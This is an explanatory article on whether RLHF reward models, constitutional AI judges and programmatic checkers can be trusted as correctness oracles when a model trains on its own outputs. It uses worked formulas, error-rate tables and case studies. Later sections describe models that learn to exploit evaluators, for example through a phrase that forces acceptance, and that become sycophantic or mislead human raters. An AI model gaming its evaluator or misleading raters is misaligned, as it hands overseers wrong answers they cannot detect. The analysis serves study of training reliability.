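# Can RLHF and Constitutional AI Evaluators Serve as Sound Correctness Oracles for Training a Model on Its Own Outputs?

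## How reward models and AI judges are used to train a model on its own outputs

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far. It writes an answer by sampling one token after another from those probabilities, so it will usually write a different answer if given the same prompt again. Researchers who train such a model further call it the policy, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt. Developers first train the model to predict text, mostly from the web, and then put it through post-training, the stages that turn it into an assistant or a solver of mathematics problems. Much of the data used in post-training is now the model's own output.

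Training a model on all of its outputs equally would mostly teach it to keep doing what it already does. The new information has to come from an evaluator, which is anything that scores, ranks or accepts outputs during training. An evaluator may be a reward model, which is a network trained on comparisons between outputs to give the preferred one a higher score; an AI judge, which is a language model that assesses outputs; or a checker, which is a program outside the model, such as an interpreter that runs a set of tests. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines self-improvement as a system helping to produce a better version of itself or its outputs, where some evaluator defines "better". Whether "better" in that sense also means correct depends a good deal on how developers make the evaluator and where they put it.

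### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a system acts, receives a numerical reward, and shifts toward the actions that earned higher rewards. The rules of a board game can supply that reward, but nobody can write a rule that scores an explanation of opportunity cost, an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) instead bases the reward on people's choices. Researchers first tried it on simulated robots and Atari games, then on text summaries, and it became widely known through ChatGPT.

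*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes the version of RLHF that set the pattern for chatbots, which OpenAI used to train a family of models named InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and fine-tuned its model GPT-3 to imitate them. The contractors then ranked model-written answers to about 33,000 prompts, four to nine answers at a time. Each ranking breaks down into pairs (six for four answers, 36 for nine), and each pair records only which answer a person preferred.

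Those pairs are the reward model's training data. The reward model is itself a language model, except that engineers replace its last layer with one that outputs a single number, the score $r(x,y)$ of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model of comparisons, in which the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ depends only on the difference between the two scores:

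$$P(y_c \succ y_r \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Training adjusts the network to lower the loss

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model gives 1.5 to the answer the person chose and 0.5 to the other. The difference is 1, so the model assigns the person's choice a probability of σ(1), about 0.73, and the loss is −ln 0.73, about 0.31. If the scores are reversed, the difference is −1, the probability falls to about 0.27, and the loss rises to about 1.31. Training raises the chosen answer's score relative to the other in both cases, but the gradient with respect to the score difference is nearly three times as large when the reward model ranks the answers incorrectly.

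Adding 100 to both scores changes nothing, since only the difference enters the formula. So the score has no natural zero, and no threshold above which an answer counts as right. (OpenAI set a zero by convention, shifting its scores so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero.) The comparisons behind the scores are also relative, since the chosen answer is only the better of those on offer. As Lambert points out, it is often not correct, and sometimes all the answers are wrong.

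The reinforcement learning comes last. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm, in OpenAI's case proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this stage and no human labels. Without some restraint the policy would move toward whatever text scores highest, including text quite unlike anything the contractors had compared, so the objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

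$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\; y\sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \right]$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy in training, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model it started from, $D$ is the set of prompts, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the policy is penalized for moving away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. The term is called the KL penalty because the average of the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution lies from another. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer that has become four times as likely as it was under the starting model is penalized by 0.1 × ln 4, or about 0.14 points. If the reward model rates that answer a full point above the alternatives, the reward still outweighs the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy close to the starting model but carries no information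 about which answers are true.

### Constitutional AI in 2022

RLHF typically takes tens of thousands of human comparisons, which are slow to collect. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic replaced some of these comparisons with a language model's judgments. They wrote a short list of principles, the constitution, and aimed to make a helpful assistant harmless without any human labels about harm.

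The researchers began with an assistant that RLHF had already made helpful, and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. In one example, a user wants help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended an app. The researchers then told the assistant to critique its answer by identifying anything harmful, unethical or illegal, and to rewrite it. The revision advised against the hacking. They ran this cycle four times on each of 182,831 prompts (people had written 42,496 of them and a language model the rest), drawing one of 16 principles at random each time. Then they fine-tuned a pretrained model on the revisions, mixing in ordinary helpful answers to keep it useful.

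"Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" reports that many of the critiques in the inspected samples were inaccurate or overstated, but that the revisions were generally less harmful than the originals. That was good enough for reducing harm. The result is less reassuring for using the same procedure to make answers correct, because a false criticism can lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

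The reinforcement learning stage closely follows RLHF. The fine-tuned model writes two answers to a prompt. A separate feedback model, usually a plain pretrained language model, receives the conversation, the two answers as options (A) and (B), and again one of 16 principles. One principle asks for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers use the probabilities the feedback model assigns to A and B as the label. If it gives A a probability of 0.8, the training target for A is 0.8, whereas a human choosing A would have made the target 1. These soft labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. When the feedback model reasoned step by step before choosing, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, and limiting them to between 0.4 and 0.6 gave the best results. The researchers then trained a preference model, their name for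 a reward model, on the comparisons and used its scores as the reward for training the policy.

The preference model learned from 182,831 comparisons that the feedback model had judged for harmlessness and 135,296 that people had judged for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles, the worked examples in the prompts and many of the prompts themselves, and the assistant that produced the first drafts had been trained on human comparisons. Neither set of labels recorded correctness as such, although a person picking the more helpful answer may well take it into account. Anthropic has continued to use the method with updated constitutions, and other developers now use AI judges to score answers against rubrics, which are lists of weighted criteria for a single prompt.

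### The self-training loop

Both procedures contain the same cycle. A model produces outputs, an evaluator selects or scores them, an algorithm updates the model on the result, and the updated model can produce the next batch. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) divides the cycle into acquiring data, selecting it, optimising the model and refining answers at the time of use, with evaluation running alongside all four. Its definition allows the loop to include outside parts such as reward models and checkers, as long as it needs no continuing human annotation. *What Improves, Who Drives It* (Liu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea through earlier methods such as STaR, in which a model writes out its reasoning on problems and then trains on a filtered selection of it. In self-rewarding language models, the model being trained also grades its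 own answers.

The simplest way to use an evaluator is best-of-N sampling, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The model writes N answers to a prompt, and the user gets the one with the highest score. In rejection sampling, the model is then fine-tuned on the highest-scoring answers. Successful implementations of rejection sampling have drawn 10 to 30 or more answers per prompt.

The training set also depends on how developers select the top-scoring answers. Lambert works through an example with five prompts and four answers to each. Taking the best answer to each prompt gives a training set with scores of 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6. Taking the five best answers overall drops the last prompt, where no answer scored above 0.6, and keeps two answers to the third. The first method keeps the best answer to every prompt, even when all four are poor. The second avoids this but compares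 scores across prompts, and Bradley-Terry training on pairs that share a prompt does not teach the reward model to score answers to different prompts on a common scale.

Rejection sampling throws the losing answers away. Preference pairs make use of them: the evaluator names a better and a worse answer among the policy's samples, and the policy trains on the contrast. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the usual method, DPO for short, which needs neither a separate reward model nor reinforcement learning. It rests on a fact about the KL-penalised objective. For any score $r$, the policy that maximises the objective has a closed form, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives as

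$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. With $\beta = 0.5$, each extra point of score multiplies an answer's odds against a rival by $e^2$, about 7.4, and it does so for a false answer exactly as for a true one.

To get from there to DPO, solve the equation for $r$. The result is $\beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula and the prompt's term cancels in the subtraction, which leaves a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

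$$L_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)$$

Again only a gap counts. In practice both answers often become less likely during training, the rejected one by more.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) works from the scores directly. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced it as a cheaper relative of PPO. PPO trains an extra network, typically about as large as the policy, to predict the score an answer will get, so that the update can favour answers that beat expectation. GRPO drops this network. It samples a group of answers to the same prompt and lets their average serve as the expectation. The advantage of answer $i$ is its score minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

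$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose a reward model scores four answers 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 1.0 and the standard deviation is about 0.61, so the advantages are +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82. The update pushes up the probability of every token in the top answer and pushes down the probability of every token in the bottom two. The answer with the average score contributes nothing. A clipping rule limits how much the update can change any one token's probability, and a KL penalty again keeps the policy close to a reference model.

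DeepSeek applied this method to about 144,000 mathematics questions, sampling 64 answers to each and scoring them with a learned reward model. Accuracy rose from 82.9 to 88.2 percent on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8 to 51.7 percent on MATH, a set of competition problems. The scores indirectly carried some information about correctness, because the reward model's training labels came from a rule that marked answers right or wrong.

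In a comparison on a smaller model, the DeepSeek team also found that fine-tuning on correct answers sampled from the current policy clearly beat fine-tuning on correct answers from the initial one. The advantage appeared late in training, once the two policies differed more. This is a good reason to draw fresh samples in every round. But as the policy changes, the reward model has to score answers unlike those it was trained on, and the team tried retraining it on new samples along the way.

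### Rewards from a checker

GRPO accepts reward scores from any source, and its best-known use today is in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which replaces the reward model with a checking function. In an example of Lambert's, the prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20. A short program extracts the final number from the answer, compares it with 77, and returns 1 for a match and 0 for anything else. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the general rule that the reward is 1 if the output is equivalent to the reference answer and 0 otherwise. Programming tasks have many correct solutions, so for those the function runs the submitted code against tests. Lambert, who belonged to the group that coined the name in 2024, recalls that they first planned to call the rewards "ground truth". They settled on "verifiable"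 because tests can check an answer even when no single true answer exists.

The arithmetic of advantages shows what changes.

| Evaluator | Scores of four answers | Advantages |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 2.0, 1.0, 0.5, 0.5 | +1.63, 0, −0.82, −0.82 |
| Checker, one answer correct | 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 |
| Checker, no answer correct | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |

When every answer in a group gets the same reward, the advantages are all zero and provide no learning signal. *RePO* (2025) treats this as a limitation of GRPO, and it does largely waste the computation spent on the group. But it also protects correctness, because four wrong answers with equal rewards don't push the policy toward any of them. A reward model will seldom give four different answers the same score. If all four are wrong and get the scores in the top row, the policy moves toward the wrong answer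 that scored highest.

The size of the score differences doesn't offer much protection either, because the formula divides by the spread. Scores of 0.02, 0.01, 0.005 and 0.005 produce practically the same advantages as scores a hundred times larger. A positive advantage means that a response scores above the group mean (*OR Else*, 2026), and nothing more.

Checkers can also miss errors. The program that checks for the answer 77 does not check the reasoning behind it, and a handful of tests on a function leaves most inputs untested. Chen and colleagues therefore reserve "verifier" for evaluators with a guarantee of soundness, which means roughly that they accept no wrong outputs, and use "judge" for learned or prompted evaluators without that guarantee.

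Training recipes for large models combine verifiable rewards with rewards from reward models or AI judges. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek released in 2025, went through a long run of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, then fine-tuning on about 800,000 samples. A last round of reinforcement learning used verifiable rewards for reasoning problems and reward models for general preferences. Several of the 2026 recipes that Lambert describes, including those for NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra and DeepSeek V4, train more than ten specialist models and merge their skills into a single student model. Developers use both kinds of reward because some tasks, such as writing an essay, giving advice or planning research, have no single correct answer to check against. For those tasks, they fall back on a reward model or an AI judge.

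*DeepSeekMath* fits all of these training methods, from plain fine-tuning to GRPO, into a single formula. Each method multiplies the gradient that would make a token more likely by a coefficient, which depends partly on the evaluator's verdict when there is an evaluator. Correctness therefore affects the update only to the extent that the verdict tracks it. *DeepSeekMath* says that existing methods "fully TRUST" the reward signal, and doubts that anyone can guarantee its reliability on very complex tasks. Even PRM800K, a carefully annotated set of mathematical reasoning steps, had about 20 percent of its labels wrong. When a policy's scores keep rising, it may be right more often, or it may be producing more of whatever the evaluator mistakes for right, and the scores alone cannot show which.

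## What it means for an evaluator to be sound

Researchers need a standard of correctness that does not depend on the evaluator to tell whether a rising score comes from more correct answers. Arithmetic provides that standard for calculations. For example, 47 × 36 is 1,692, so an answer of 1,682 is wrong even if the model explains it clearly. Other outputs need more than arithmetic before anyone can judge them right or wrong.

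### What correctness depends on

A program is correct only relative to a specification, an account of what it should do. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026), a review of 83 studies of language models in software testing, gives the example of a function that reports whether a year is a leap year. Years divisible by 4 are leap years, except those divisible by 100 but not by 400. A function that checks only for divisibility by 4 gives the right result for 2000, 2023 and 2024 but the wrong one for 1900, so it passes a test suite that contains only the first three years.

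A proof is correct if every step follows from the axioms and the earlier steps, and the last step is the statement in question. A proof kernel, a small program that checks formal proofs, can verify the steps but not whether the formal statement captures the problem the mathematician had in mind. *From Solvers to Research* (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) stresses this limit. Proofs in ordinary prose also raise the question of how much repair a reader should allow. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) describes eleven OpenAI preprints in which an AI checking system named OSVerify found nontrivial mistakes. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the main conclusions survived revision. A grader should therefore have failed all eleven if it was judging the texts as written, but perhaps passed them if it was judging only the theorems.

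A factual claim is correct if the world is as the claim describes it, but questions often don't specify everything the answer depends on. For example, water boils at 100 degrees Celsius at sea level and at about 88 in La Paz. Medical advice is even harder to judge because it mixes factual claims with value judgments. Trials can show whether a drug lowers the risk of stroke, but whether a lower risk is worth daily nausea depends on what the patient cares about. Two competent doctors who agree on all the evidence may therefore recommend different things. An evaluator can be wrong about the trials, but there may be no fact that makes it right or wrong to score one doctor's recommendation above the other's.

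Software testers have long faced a version of this problem. They call a procedure that tells correct behaviour from incorrect a test oracle, a term that dates from 1978, and the difficulty of obtaining one the oracle problem. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues define a test oracle as a partial function, so it may return no verdict on some cases. They also define a "ground truth" oracle that always gives the right answer, but admit that nobody can know it except in trivial cases. *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects the assumption that each system has a single ground truth, because engineers may disagree about the right behaviour.

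When no fact settles an answer, developers can limit the evaluator to the parts that facts do settle, such as the trial results in the medical example, or they can stipulate a standard, such as the majority view of a named panel of doctors. Barr and colleagues allow this second option and note that correctness then becomes a subjective human assessment. Stipulating a standard is reasonable for the tone of a letter, but for a sum it only avoids the problem by redefining "correct". If "correct" meant "preferred by the raters", a reward model would only have to predict the raters' preferences, and 1,682 would become the right answer whenever enough raters preferred it by mistake.

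It therefore matters what one would cite to defend a pass or a fail, which Mughal and Bilal call the source of authority. An oracle may rest on a specification, a second implementation, a person's criteria, or only what a language model absorbed in training. The term "LLM as a judge" describes a mechanism without specifying its source of authority. In their scheme, a rubric that a person writes for a single run counts as that person's criteria, while a lasting, inspectable description of the intended behaviour counts as a specification. A constitution is also lasting and inspectable, but a principle that favours honest answers doesn't contain the date of a treaty. An AI judge applying that principle to a claim about the date must rely on its own knowledge unless someone gives it a reference.

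### Soundness and completeness

In logic, a proof system is sound if every formula it can prove is valid, and complete if it can prove every valid formula. The same pair of ideas applies to evaluators. Let $G(x,y)=1$ mean that output $y$ is in fact a correct answer to prompt $x$, and let $V(x,y)=1$ mean that the evaluator accepts it. Following Barr and colleagues, the definitions are

$$\text{sound: } V(x,y)=1 \Rightarrow G(x,y)=1 \qquad\qquad \text{complete: } G(x,y)=1 \Rightarrow V(x,y)=1$$

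A sound evaluator has no false positives, and a complete one has no false negatives. A correctness oracle needs both properties, because its verdict must be right whether it accepts or rejects an answer. If an evaluator is sound but not complete, every answer it accepts is correct, but an answer it rejects may be correct too.

Staats, Whalen and Heimdahl (2011), in *Programs, Tests, and Oracles*, give everyday examples of incomplete and unsound oracles. An oracle that expects exactly 1⅓ is incomplete because it rejects a program that returns 1.3334, even where that precision is ample. An oracle that checks only some of a program's outputs is unsound because it misses faults in the rest. They say that oracles in practice are "rarely sound".

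Soundness by itself is cheap. As Meyer, in *Soundness and Completeness*, observes, an analyser that rejects every case is perfectly sound, and one that accepts every case is perfectly complete. Having both is impossible in general for interesting properties of programs, by a result known as Rice's theorem. Meyer would sooner give up some completeness, because a missed error does more damage than a false alarm, but adds that people abandon tools that raise too many false alarms. (Bug-finding tools often count a reported bug as the "positive", which swaps false positives and false negatives. Here a positive is always an accepted output.)

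Training gives a stronger reason to put soundness first. When an evaluator rejects a correct answer, the policy mostly loses a useful example, though repeated rejections of one style of correct answer may teach it to avoid that style. When an evaluator accepts a wrong answer, the policy learns the error. *TinyMonOS* (2026), an account of an operating system written entirely by AI, calls a false pass the most dangerous output an oracle can produce, because the agent trusts it. One of the project's tests checked that a program could store values in arrays and read them back. A broken multiplication instruction was producing wrong array positions, but the test used the same wrong formula for writing and reading, so every value came back as expected and the test kept passing. No other test exposed the weakness, which was discovered during the search for the multiplication bug.

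Soundness is also relative to a purpose. In Meyer's example, an analyser wrongly labels some reachable code as dead. If its job is to warn programmers about bad style, this is a false alarm and makes the analyser incomplete. But the same error makes it unsound if a compiler relies on it to delete dead code, because it has approved a harmful deletion. The evaluator in Anthropic's 2022 constitutional AI experiment judged harmlessness. A polite refusal to multiply 47 by 36 is harmless but isn't a correct answer, so an evaluator could be sound for harmlessness and still accept many outputs that are not correct answers.

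The definitions fit reward models awkwardly, since a reward model only gives a score, with no natural threshold for acceptance. We could instead count an answer as accepted if training makes it more likely. Then even a reward model that always ranked correct answers above wrong ones would be unsound under GRPO, because when every answer in a group is wrong, GRPO still makes the highest-scoring one more likely.

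An AI judge may also accept an answer in one run and reject it in the next. Barr and colleagues relax the definition to allow for this. A probabilistic oracle is sound if every output it accepts with a probability clearly above one half is correct. Running the judge enough times then shows, to any desired level of confidence, whether the probability is above or below one half. But repetition only removes the randomness. If a judge accepts a particular wrong proof 95% of the time, most of a hundred runs will accept it too. Liu reports that twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft of a proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. OSVerify, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, then found one.

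### Error rates and base rates

Since real evaluators make mistakes, researchers measure how often. The true-positive rate $t$ is the share of correct outputs that the evaluator accepts. The false-positive rate $f$ is the share of wrong outputs that it accepts. Soundness requires $f=0$, and completeness requires $t=1$. Youden's J combines the two rates:

$$J = t - f$$

J is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate, such as a coin toss. It is negative for an evaluator that accepts wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones.

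None of these numbers gives the share of accepted answers that are correct, which is what matters to anyone who trains on them. That share is the precision, and it also depends on the base rate $p$, the fraction of the policy's answers that are correct to begin with:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{p\,t}{p\,t + (1-p)\,f}$$

Take an evaluator that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones, and let the policy write 1,000 answers.

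| Policy is right | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| half the time | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| one time in five | 180 | 80 | 69% |
| one time in fifty | 18 | 98 | 15.5% |

The evaluator has the same error rates in each row, but the quality of the training data falls from excellent to poor. Acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by a fixed factor, $t/f$, which is 9 here. Even odds become 9 to 1, but odds of 1 to 49 become only 9 to 49. If the policy is right one time in fifty, an evaluator with the same true-positive rate would need a false-positive rate of about 0.2% to reach 90% precision.

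When J is positive, the share of correct answers is higher among those the evaluator accepts than among all the policy's answers, and in simple models of training the sign of J determines whether the policy gets better or worse. But J doesn't measure soundness. An evaluator that accepts 80% of correct answers and no wrong ones has a J of 0.8, the same as the evaluator in the table. If the policy is right one time in fifty, every answer this evaluator accepts is correct, compared with 15.5% of those accepted by the evaluator in the table. Accuracy is no better a guide, because an evaluator that rejects everything from the same policy gives the right verdict 98% of the time.

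Liu describes a standard under which a judge should catch as many wrong proofs as possible while rejecting at most a small fraction of correct ones. On Hard2Verify, a collection of 163 invalid and 37 valid solutions, an AI judge built on a deliberately weak model had to accept about 46% of the invalid solutions in order to reject no more than 5% of the valid ones. It therefore accepted about 74 invalid solutions and 36 or 37 valid ones, a precision of about one third. OSVerify, which has one agent propose errors and another confirm them, accepted about 15% of the invalid solutions with the same underlying model, for a precision of about 60%. On two other collections, the plain judge could meet the 5% limit only by accepting every solution.

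### The Erdős problems

Low base rates are normal on problems that nobody is known to have solved, which is where AI is most interesting. In December 2025, researchers at Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, a mathematics agent built on Gemini Deep Think, on 700 problems listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's conjectures. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports the full results, including the failures. Aletheia's verifier, which reads proofs in ordinary language, passed 212 of the 700 responses as potentially correct. Mathematicians then graded those 212. They set 12 aside as ambiguous, in some cases because the question was open-ended, and gave a verdict on the other 200.

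| Human verdict | Solutions | Share of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Technically correct | 63 | 31.5% |
| – of these, answered the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So the verifier's precision was 31.5% by one standard of correctness and 6.5% by another. The other 50 technically correct solutions were mathematically valid but answered the wrong question. Some problem statements were too easy because of slips by the website or by Erdős himself, but more often Aletheia read a technical term in a legitimate way that differed from the database's. A formal proof kernel would not have helped here, since it would have checked the proofs against the same misread statements. Of the 13 solutions that met the stricter standard, eight were already in the literature, and Aletheia either located or rediscovered them.

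The mathematicians graded only the solutions the verifier passed, so the study yields a precision but no true-positive rate, false-positive rate or J. The precision alone therefore doesn't show that the verifier was bad. The evaluator from the worked example would also have had a precision of 31.5% if about one in twenty of Aletheia's answers were right, and so would a coin toss if about one in three were right. The verifier was still useful, because it cut 700 problems to a number that a small team could read, but the team could not treat a pass as proof that a solution was correct. If the 200 solutions had gone straight into a training set, more than two thirds of the examples would have contained flawed mathematics.

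### Three strengths of claim

Claims that an evaluator is "accurate" or "reliable" can mean quite different things, depending on which outputs they cover.

The weakest claim is about average accuracy on a fixed test set. Researchers collect outputs with known labels, run the evaluator and count its mistakes. The result depends on the collection as much as on the evaluator. Liu reports results for a version of OSVerify whose error-confirming agent had extra training. With a 5% limit on rejected valid solutions in each collection, it accepted about 10% of the invalid solutions in one collection, 17% in Hard2Verify and 38% in a collection built from problems that mathematicians had met in their own research.

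A stronger claim is that the evaluator is accurate on what the current policy produces. This matters for the next training step, and researchers can test it by having experts grade a sample of the policy's answers. But the test covers only the current policy, and the update changes that policy by favouring whatever the evaluator accepted, including wrong answers. Suppose one wrong answer in 10,000 contains a phrase that always makes the evaluator accept it. The phrase will hardly affect the false-positive rate measured on today's policy, but if a later policy uses it in every answer, the rate will be 100%.

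The strongest claim is that an evaluator accepts no wrong output that a policy could be trained to produce, and only this is soundness in the strict sense. Staats and colleagues make a similar distinction between an oracle that is sound for one test and an oracle that is sound for all tests. A language model's next-token probabilities are never exactly zero, so in principle training can make any text up to the length limit likely. A single accepted wrong output refutes the claim, and no finite number of successes can establish it. If an evaluator accepts none of 1,000 wrong answers in a random sample, one can say with 95% confidence that its false-positive rate on answers of that kind is below about 0.3%. DeepSeek's mathematics run called for more than nine million answers. If half of nine million were wrong, a rate of 0.3% would let through about 14,000 of them. Going beyond such estimates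 requires an argument about how the evaluator works, of the kind that mathematicians can give for a proof kernel but nobody has given for a large neural network.

### The argument for relying on these evaluators

Developers who train on the verdicts of reward models and AI judges rarely claim strict soundness. Their case is that the verdicts are good enough for training to make the model more correct, round after round. Spelled out, it has five premises:

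1. That people prefer an answer, or that it complies with written principles, is evidence that it is correct.
2. This remains evidence while developers train a model to win the preference or the verdict of compliance.
3. The evaluator does not share the model's mistakes.
4. The evaluator can judge answers that the model cannot reliably produce.
5. Gains carry over from one round of training to the next.

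Each premise has a strong form and a weak one. An evaluator must meet much stronger conditions to be strictly sound than to provide a useful signal.

| Premise | What strict soundness needs | What a useful signal needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | Acceptance guarantees correctness | Correct answers win acceptance more often than wrong ones (J above 0) |
| 2. Survives training | The guarantee covers every output that training could reach | J stays above 0 until training stops or developers replace the evaluator |
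| 3. Separate mistakes | No shared mistake ever leads to acceptance | The evaluator catches a fair share of the model's mistakes |
| 4. Reach | The evaluator accepts no wrong answer that is too hard for it, and may reject the right ones | The evaluator recognises some correct answers that the model seldom finds |
| 5. Carry-over | Nothing | Later rounds keep and extend the gains, if there are later rounds |

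The fourth premise requires an evaluator to be both sound and useful. A sound evaluator can be quite weak, provided that it rejects any answer it cannot follow. To be useful, it must recognise at least some good answers at the edge of the model's ability, since a model gains little from training only on what it can already do reliably. Soundness also does not guarantee the fifth premise. A policy trained only on correct answers could still get worse in later rounds, for instance by repeating a few kinds of solution and forgetting the rest.

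The third premise is a matter of degree, and Mughal and Bilal offer a rough scale for it. An independently developed program is a strong reference for testing another program. Agreement among several programs from the same language model is a much weaker reference, because they may all contain the same error.

Whether repeated training can make up for an unsound evaluator depends on whether the evaluator's mistakes are random or systematic. Suppose the policy starts out right one time in fifty, the evaluator accepts 90% of correct and 10% of wrong answers, and after each round the policy reproduces the mix of answers that the evaluator accepted. If the error rates stay the same, the odds of a correct answer grow ninefold each round, and the share of correct answers rises from 2% to 15.5%, then 62%, then 94%. An evaluator far from sound would then have turned a very poor solver into a good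 one in three rounds. But the wrong answers in the second round are copies of answers the evaluator has already accepted. If its mistakes were random, it will reject 90% of these copies. If they were systematic, meaning that they depend on features of the answers themselves, it will accept the same answers again, right and wrong alike, and the policy will stay at 15.5% however many rounds follow.

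## Human preference and correctness

For RLHF, the first premise of the argument is that people's preference for an answer is evidence that the answer is correct. Since a reward model learns from raters' choices, what it estimates, given enough data, is how often raters prefer one answer to another. Suppose a share $q$ of raters would prefer answer A to answer B, and let $d$ be A's score minus B's. Averaged over many raters, the loss on this pair is

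$$L(d) = -q\log\sigma(d) - (1-q)\log\sigma(-d), \qquad \frac{dL}{dd} = \sigma(d) - q$$

The loss is lowest where $\sigma(d)=q$, which means $d = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$. This formula has no term for correctness. Suppose answer A is a confident, well-laid-out explanation of why 47 × 36 is 1,682, answer B gives only the correct product, 1,692, and 70% of hurried raters prefer A. A perfectly trained reward model then scores the wrong answer about 0.85 points higher. More comparisons would make that estimate more precise but would not make the model favor the right answer.

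Training then magnifies the raters' preference. Under the closed-form solution of the KL-penalised objective, the odds of A against B grow by a factor of $(7/3)^{1/\beta}$, which is about 5.4 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and nearly 4,800 when $\beta$ is 0.1.

Few raters would get this sum wrong if they checked it, but many answers take far longer to check than to read. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) cites earlier studies in which people took shortcuts, overlooked subtle errors, and approved flawed answers that were assertive or long, or that agreed with them. A rater who goes by detail and confidence may well do better than chance, because a detailed, confident answer from a colleague is probably right more often than a vague one. But these cues stop helping when training makes wrong answers just as detailed and confident as right ones.

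### How often raters agree

OpenAI's contractors for InstructGPT agreed with one another on about 73% of comparisons. The reward models correctly predicted about 72% of the choices made by contractors whose labels they were trained on, and about 70% of those made by other contractors. Anthropic's early results were similar. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) cites an accuracy of about 72% for a preference model with 52 billion parameters. By 2022, a reward model could predict a rater's choice about as well as another rater could.

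Agreement between raters is weak evidence of correctness, though. Suppose each pair has one right and one wrong answer, and each rater independently picks the right one with probability $a$. Two raters then agree with probability $a^2 + (1-a)^2$, so 73% agreement implies that each is right about 84% of the time. This inference fails without independence, because raters who are all fooled in the same way agree perfectly even when they are wrong.

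*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) examines a dataset in which several people rated each response from 0 to 4. Their ratings differed by at least two points on 42% of responses for correctness and 43% for helpfulness, even though there is more often a fact to settle whether a response is correct. About a quarter of responses received both low and high marks for correctness. In a second dataset, by contrast, raters agreed fully about harmlessness on 87% of the examples.

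### Agreement with the user

Sycophancy is a model's habit of seeking approval in unwanted ways, such as endorsing a user's mistake. To look for its source in the preference data, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of answers from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons by 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, more assertive or closer to the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted 71.3% of held-out choices, nearly as many as the large preference model. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the most predictive features. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be preferred, and no single feature changed that probability by more than about six percentage points.

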